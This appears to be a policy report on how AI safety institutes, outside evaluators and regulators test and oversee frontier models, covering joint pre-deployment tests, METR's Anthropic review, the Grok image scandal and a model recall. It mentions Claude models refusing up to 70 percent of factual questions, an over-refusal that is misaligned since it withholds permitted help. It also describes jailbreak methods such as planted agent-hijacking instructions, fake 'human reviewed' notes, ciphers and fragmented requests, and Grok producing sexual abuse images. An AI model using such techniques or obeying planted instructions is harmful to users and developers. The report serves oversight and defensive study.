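The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. That June, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute, which did not yet have an access agreement with the company. When the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to both developers.

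Their first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published the results in November 2024 as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Both institutes tested the same four areas (biology, hacking, software development and safeguards), but each mostly used its own tests. On the American institute's hacking challenges, which were all public, Claude solved 32.5 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 35 percent. The British institute used both public and private challenges. At its "apprentice" level, Claude solved 36 percent and the best of the other models solved 29 percent.

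These gaps are small, but someone who saw only one institute's figures could have been misled about whether Claude had overtaken its rivals. Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards, and this finding was more convincing because they reached it separately. The US centre has since stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't compare the two institutes' results on newer models.

By 2025 the institutes were also helping developers repair their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a fairly clear division of labour. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. It found two, and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent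 reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on any website the user had logged into. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. The two teams met roughly once a week. The testers broke a prototype, the engineers strengthened it, and the testers tried again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product changes, better enforcement of OpenAI's rules and extra training for the systems that detect harmful requests. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range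 of harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms.

US CAISI and UK AISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic redesigned the system after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. At the busiest times, testers and engineers were in touch daily. Anthropic credits the two institutes jointly, so it isn't clear whether they found different flaws or the same ones.

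The companies were writing about their own products and had an incentive to emphasize flaws they had already fixed. Still, their accounts are specific, and they suggest that quick fixes depended on testers talking directly to the engineers who could change the system. The testers also had agreements that established in advance what they could share, whereas in 2001 an FBI agent and a CIA analyst could meet without either knowing what the other was allowed to say.

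Neither company mentions an institute warning it about a flaw found in the other's product, although both had trouble with universal jailbreaks. The institutes may give such warnings privately, as far as their confidentiality terms allow.

### The international network's exercises

More institutes joined in through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 and ran three joint exercises in its first year. The first was a pilot led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. Members tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text. According to NIST, they recorded exactly how they ran each test and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

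In its second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The members also used an AI model to grade answers, and its agreement with human reviewers also varied by language. An institute that tests only in English would miss both problems, and few institutes have the staff to check ten languages alone.

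The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise.

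Small choices in test design matter especially with agents. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at a hacking task. An institute that scores single attempts would report 20 percent, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success would report about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Both would be right. Time limits, the tools an agent can use and the wording of its instructions can also change scores. The network ran these exercises mainly to study such effects, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is safer.

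In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members dropped "safety" from the name, and the network now concentrates on the science of testing. Its main product in 2026 was *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing. More may follow. In a parliamentary answer, Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a British minister wrote that UK AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

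A common guide makes results easier to compare, but each institute still has to negotiate with the developer for access to an unreleased model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have begun to examine the companies as well as the models. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator that asks four companies the same questions can compare their answers, and other evaluators have less reason to ask again.

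Later that year, METR took its closest look at a single company, investigating how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but let it use its models for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this kind of access "employee-like".

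METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

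METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about the subject in its August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version METR had read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Only an evaluator who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in wording. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's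 own early warning threshold.

METR does not always get this much access. Another METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the report's internal version. The review disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. Despite this relationship, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

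### What the redactions removed

Under the agreement for the longer assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

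A government institute that reads the public report learns METR's verdict and some of its reasons. It can't check the redacted reasons or compare Anthropic's bottlenecks with what it knows about OpenAI's. If it wants to predict whether the acceleration will continue, it has to make its own request to Anthropic, so redaction can lead to duplicated work. Some evidence is missing from METR's report altogether because Anthropic, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

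Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the redacted material was too commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to keep it from a committee.

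Anthropic has some reason for caution. The report warns that AI development is accelerating, and technical details could help other companies accelerate too. Evaluators who hold company secrets are also targets for theft. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

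A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued against relying on evaluators' private judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she pointed out that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because they broadly agree on accounting methods. AI evaluators have no similar agreement, so others need to see the evidence to judge whether they have interpreted it well.

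METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR seems to have handled this carefully, but readers who can't see the evidence have to place more trust in such precautions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to everyone else. This seems a better default than Anthropic's. The company's argument is strong against publishing the evidence but much weaker against showing it to a few officials bound to secrecy. According to its website, METR already has a partnership with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But it would presumably need Anthropic's permission to show them the missing pages.

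### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards turned off. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to help simulated users with harmful projects, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 did better. OpenAI found that Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when users tried to override them, but did less well than o3 on some jailbreak tests. Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a factual accuracy test, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

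Each company had built its tests around its own models and knew less about how to get the best results from the other's, so the comparisons are rough. The exercise also came too late to affect the models' release. But the testers had skills and computing power that few outside evaluators could match, and as rivals they had little reason to overlook flaws. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate flaws, which is a good argument for publishing both sets of results together, as the companies did.

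### When safety teams ban the testers

A researcher looking for jailbreaks sends a model the same kinds of requests a criminal would, so the developer's misuse team may suspend the researcher's account and end the test. OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI and acknowledged that its monitoring would probably catch an ordinary user who tried the same things. An academic without such an arrangement has to risk suspension or test only what the rules allow.

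Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue people for doing good-faith safety research under agreed rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical one). Because criminals would claim to be researchers too, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance. Independent vetting would also stop developers from giving access only to researchers they like. The paper also suggests that people who lose their accounts should have a fair way to appeal. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a narrower version, for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice.

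Developers can already exempt safety testing from access bans when they want to. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety testing. With little effort, developers could extend this exception to less powerful researchers by keeping a register of testing accounts for misuse teams to check before they close an account.

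A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who finds one may not know whom to tell, and a company that is told may not warn its competitors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a coordination centre to pass them to every company likely to be affected. The centre would help with flaws that several models share, which the 2025 work by CAISI and UK AISI left to private arrangements. But it would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security.

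### Tests that lose their value

Publishing a test lets other evaluators check and use it, but it also puts the questions on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model trained on the answers may score well without having the skill being tested. This can happen without anyone cheating, and it makes the test less reliable for every evaluator who uses it.

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a good benchmark can stop being useful. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, which professional programmers had checked. It became one of the most common ways to compare coding models. Because the projects were public, so were the human-written solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training,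 and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Evaluators can keep their test questions private, as UK AISI does. Even then, a developer may log questions sent through its ordinary service, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the company won't store them or train on them. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to avoid repeating the questions or to spot an evaluator's mistakes. Two institutes can reduce this problem by telling each other which skills they have tested and how, while limiting access to the questions themselves to a few people.

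### Shared methods and independent ones

SWE-bench Verified had two faults that affect how much evaluators should share. Its answers leaked, which is a reason to keep some tests private. Its marking was also faulty, which is a reason not to depend on one test, however carefully people checked it at the start. Everyone who used it inherited the same errors, so similar scores from ten evaluators would not have been ten independent confirmations. The German intelligence offices faced a similar risk when one office's evidence of extremism could come from another's informant.

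Pressure for common methods is growing because companies dislike answering the same question in several formats and regulators want results they can compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announced that the company had helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into open specifications for assessing AI. These specifications could prevent a lot of duplicated work, but if developers have too much influence over them, they could also lead every evaluator to overlook whatever the developers would rather not measure.

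The best arrangement is probably to share procedures and vary the tests. Institutes can agree to report how many attempts they allowed, which tools an agent had and which safeguards were switched off. Reporting these details would have made the 2024 hacking scores easier to interpret. Institutes can still write their own questions and try their own attacks. For the most serious risks, at least two teams should work without seeing each other's results until both have finished. That takes more of the developer's time, and in the few days before a release an institute may have to choose between repeating someone else's test and testing something new.

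## Grok and ChatGPT under many regulators at once

Unlike testing institutes, which see only what a developer agrees to show them, regulators can demand answers. A chatbot with users in dozens of countries may face demands from dozens of regulators at once. European data protection authorities faced this problem with ChatGPT in 2023. It recurred on a larger scale in 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children.

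### ChatGPT and the Italian fine

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, one "lead authority" normally oversees a company's cross-border business. This is the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority, and every national authority could investigate ChatGPT on behalf of its country's residents.

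Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante suspended its order on April 11 in return for a list of changes, but continued its investigation.

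Several other authorities opened their own cases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, formed a task force. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, its mandate was to exchange information about dealings with OpenAI and current cases, coordinate the authorities' public statements, and identify issues that needed a common approach. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reported that the task force also drew up a joint list of questions. This directly addressed duplication, since OpenAI might otherwise have had to answer the same question in many versions. But the task force could not fine OpenAI or make an authority drop its case.

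OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, between the data leak and the Italian ban. On February 15, 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment and became the company's lead authority. Several other authorities still had older cases open, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. Others sent their files to Dublin. Italy's Garante continued its own case, and that November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis.

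On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up a main establishment before the final decision. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing violations, and that the ones it had found were already over. The judge answered that a court would then have to examine the violations before it could determine which authority had jurisdiction over them.

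Three years after the ban, the Italian case had produced no valid ruling on how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and the question had passed to Ireland. Canadian regulators, whose investigation did not depend on which European authority was in charge, found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

The Garante could have avoided this by handing over its file in February 2024, though its mistake was not obvious. The court did not make it pay OpenAI's costs because it considered the legal questions new enough to excuse it from doing so.

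The ruling clarifies who decides, but it also lets a company change its investigator during a case. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and a company expanding in Europe needs an office there. Still, PPC Land argues that the system rewards companies for settling where the authority is overworked or slow, and critics have long said this about Ireland. In January 2025 an EU court ruled against the Irish authority in a dispute over a May 2018 complaint about Meta.

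Ireland does impose large fines, and it accounted for about 46 percent of the value of all GDPR fines in 2025, almost entirely because of one decision against TikTok. Other authorities can also overrule a lead authority they consider too lenient. When several of them objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, the EDPB required a higher fine, and Ireland set it at €225 million in 2021. This check works only once the lead authority has produced a draft, so it is better at correcting weak decisions than preventing delays.

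### The Grok images

Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social network Musk also controls. In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users created and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

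Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. By mid-February, at least eight authorities had acted.

| Authority | Legal question | Main powers | Steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and remove them quickly? | Fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; can ask a court to block X | Opened its case on January 12; narrowed it on October 14; no finding yet |
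| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Did X and xAI handle personal data lawfully? | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Opened investigations on February 3 |
| European Commission | Did X assess and limit the risks of adding Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires? | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Ordered X to keep its documents on January 8; opened a case on January 26; still undecided in early December |
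| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Did X comply with GDPR when Grok processed Europeans' data? | Fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; can order a halt | Opened an inquiry on February 17 |
| Paris prosecutors | Did X or its managers commit crimes, such as helping to spread child abuse images? | Searches and criminal charges | Widened an existing investigation in January; searched X's Paris office on February 3 |
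| Indonesian government | Did Grok produce illegal sexual material? | Blocking | Blocked Grok on January 10; restored it conditionally on February 1 |
| Malaysian communications regulator | Did Grok produce illegal sexual material? | Blocking and legal action | Blocked Grok on January 11; restored it on January 23 |
| California attorney general | Did xAI break state laws on child abuse images and sexual deepfakes? | Lawsuits for penalties and court orders | Opened an investigation on January 14; ordered xAI to stop on January 16 |

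Geopolitical Monitor (2026) adds that India demanded compliance reports and that US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

Ofcom has given the fullest public account of its work. Companies must answer its information requests accurately and on time or risk a fine. Ofcom also planned to have its researchers test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts could see pornography on X without proof that their owners were adults. X fixed this immediately. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal images.

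Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. Before it can conclude that X broke the law, it must publish a provisional decision and let the company reply.

### Repeated questions and separate laws

The authorities were often examining different questions, so much of this activity was not duplication. Le Monde reported in March that the Paris prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Motive could decide a criminal case, but it matters much less to Ofcom, which has to judge whether X's systems were good enough.

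The laws also covered different companies, so Britain would have had a gap in oversight if it had relied on Ofcom alone. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with each other, and Ofcom has warned that it limits action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. An image made in Grok's own app and never posted may therefore be beyond Ofcom's reach. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, mentions a separate investigation by the Information Commissioner's Office. That investigation covers both X and xAI because data protection law applies to any company that decides how to use people's data.

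The investigations overlap mostly in the facts they need to establish. Ofcom and the Commission both need to know what X understood about Grok's risks, which safeguards it had and how quickly it removed images. The British and Irish data protection authorities are applying laws with a common origin to the same photographs, and before Britain left the EU one lead authority could have handled both cases. Ofcom and the Irish authority are investigating the same Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company. Its lawyers have probably answered some questions several times, but regulators rarely publish their requests, so outsiders can't tell how often.

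There is less public evidence that the authorities shared what they learned. In February, data protection authorities from dozens of countries issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. It set out what they expected of companies, but it was less practical than the ChatGPT task force's shared questions, because such a statement does not stop different authorities from asking a company the same things.

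Sharing information would not have helped with one of the earlier failures. The Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to report every year on the risks its service creates. X had filed three reports, and none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. A regulator in another country could have read all three reports without finding any warning, because X had decided for itself which products to cover. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to make clear that platforms may not make that decision themselves.

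### Quick pressure and a patchwork of rules

In the week before January 15, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened investigations. By the 15th, X had announced measures to stop users from making explicit edits of people's pictures, and Ofcom called this "a welcome development". It is impossible to say which regulator's action persuaded X, but together they got a response much faster than a single investigation would have.

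Blocking Grok is crude, because it also stops people from using it for homework or holiday plans. But the two Asian governments blocked it over one weekend, and the company had to satisfy each of them to restore access. Fines usually take longer, because authorities have to give the company time to defend itself and their decisions have to survive an appeal. The two approaches complement each other fairly well.

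The restrictions were patchy. According to Geopolitical Monitor, xAI promised to comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". This protects the people in the pictures poorly, since a user in one country can humiliate someone in another. The new measures were also unreliable. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the user had said that the person did not consent.

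Geopolitical Monitor calls the affair a "textbook case of fragmented response" and says that nobody stopped the images. The article is right that no authority could act for the others, but it is less convincing when it treats the number of separate responses as the problem. Vergnolle points out that the US administration is putting heavy pressure on European regulators to relax enforcement of the Digital Services Act. If the Commission gave in, the prosecutors in Paris and the data protection authority in Dublin could continue, whereas a single global regulator that gave in would leave no other authority to act.

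A more modest way to reduce the inconsistency is for regulators to pool their expertise under the laws they already have, as Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025) of the Bank of Italy recommend in *From principles to practice*. They consider a broad international agreement on AI unlikely and warn that regulators who each tackle AI alone will duplicate work and make the law less predictable. One of their models is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office.

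Shared testing seems a good fit for Grok because regulators can share tests of what a chatbot will produce without agreeing on what the law should be. If Ofcom's researchers have recorded how Grok responds to a request, officials in Dublin and Brussels could use the same recording, as far as British law lets Ofcom pass it on.

### Who supervises AI systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between general-purpose models and the systems that companies build with them, such as chatbots. Originally, only the Commission supervised the models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervised most systems. The AI Office also had some powers over a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model.

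Before most of the AI Act applied, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected its enforcers and those of other digital laws, including the Digital Services Act, to interfere with each other's work. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, they also considered whether the EU-level work should sit inside the Commission, go to separate agencies, or be split between the two, and they preferred the combination.

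The EU went further towards the Commission. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The AI Office now has sole responsibility under the act for two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, or by another company in the same group
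- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves count as one

The first group has exceptions, including some systems that police, banks and courts use and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National authorities supervise these and nearly everything else. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models and prohibited uses began on August 2. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission acknowledged that much would depend on governments giving their national authorities enough resources.

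Grok on X falls under the AI Office on both counts. Opening a subsidiary in another EU country would not change this, because the rule depends on what the product is and who made it. The amendments therefore avoid the weakness that ended the Italian case against OpenAI.

The drawback is that national authorities now depend on one office. An authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. It must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and it may decline if it explains why. If a national authority had made such a request on the day Ofcom first contacted X, the deadline would have fallen in early May, after Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked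 Grok and let it back in.

The amendments also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers tools designed for this purpose, as well as general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their makers have not installed reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves room for people to test whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material, if national law gives them a defence.

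Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when the Commission had not finished enforcing the existing one. The objection is fair, since X was already required to assess its risks when the scandal began. But the ban may be easier to enforce. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that X's assessment and precautions were inadequate, and X can dispute whether the assessment had to cover Grok at all. The main questions under the ban are what Grok produces and whether its safeguards are reasonable.

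GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act could now all apply to the same picture in the EU. The amendments are meant to prevent conflicts between them. For an AI system inside a large platform, officials are supposed to start with the risk assessment that the platform files under the Digital Services Act. The authorities enforcing that law and the AI Act should exchange views regularly and take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct. Data protection authorities, however, keep their powers to question companies directly.

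Under the preamble, officials may also use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preamble. Since the Commission enforces both laws against X, one group of its officials could hold documents about Grok that another group may not use without X's permission. If X refused, the AI Office would have to demand the same documents again under its own powers.

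The restriction exists for a good reason, since companies hand over documents under threat of a fine and for a stated purpose, and they need some protection against officials who want to search the same files for other offences. The FBI's wall had a similar origin, but the AI Office is better placed than the FBI's criminal investigators were because it can request the documents itself. It still has to know what to ask for, and cautious colleagues may be unsure how much they are allowed to tell it.

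## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Ofcom and the European Commission spent most of 2026 gathering evidence about Grok. In June the US government forced a different AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, off the market three days after its release and about a day after receiving a warning about it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

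### Who could use Mythos Preview

Fable was a restricted version of Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. In April 2026 the company gave an early version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. It did not release the model to the public because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Most of the organisations used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

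CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. This civilian agency helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves against hackers, and their security teams often rely on it to tell them which threats to deal with first. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency could not try it for itself. Neither Anthropic nor CISA would explain why. The administration had been shrinking CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff.

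The NSA's access was also odd because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, whose leaders had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios noted in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they endangered national security. British intelligence officials also had access, through UK AISI.

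The White House's national cyber director and the Treasury were both negotiating for more access in April. American agencies seem to have obtained the model largely through their own dealings with Anthropic, which is a poor way to decide who most needs to study a dangerous model.

### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same new model. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

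Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, filters of the kind that CAISI and UK AISI had tested in 2025. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only material blocked as a precaution. Users found the extra blocking frustrating, but the public release depended on it.

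Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew about all of this testing, but each outside group knew mainly about its own part. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week earlier, but its voluntary testing scheme did not exist yet.

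UK AISI probably came closest to bypassing Fable's safeguards. On release day Xander Davies, who leads its red team (which attacks models to find weaknesses), announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. His team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that after two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic described the result in the document it published about Fable, so American officials could have read about it three days before they acted.

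Another testing group, 0DIN, had evidence that it did not publish until later. Hall (2026) wrote in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks the group already knew about had worked on Fable on the first day. By comparison, 91 had worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The number of jailbreaks does not measure how much harm an attacker could have done with them.

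### Amazon's report and the order of June 12

Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested billions of dollars in the company, made the finding that led to Fable's recall. Its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon phoned administration officials and shared a report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, but nobody has published what the companies said.

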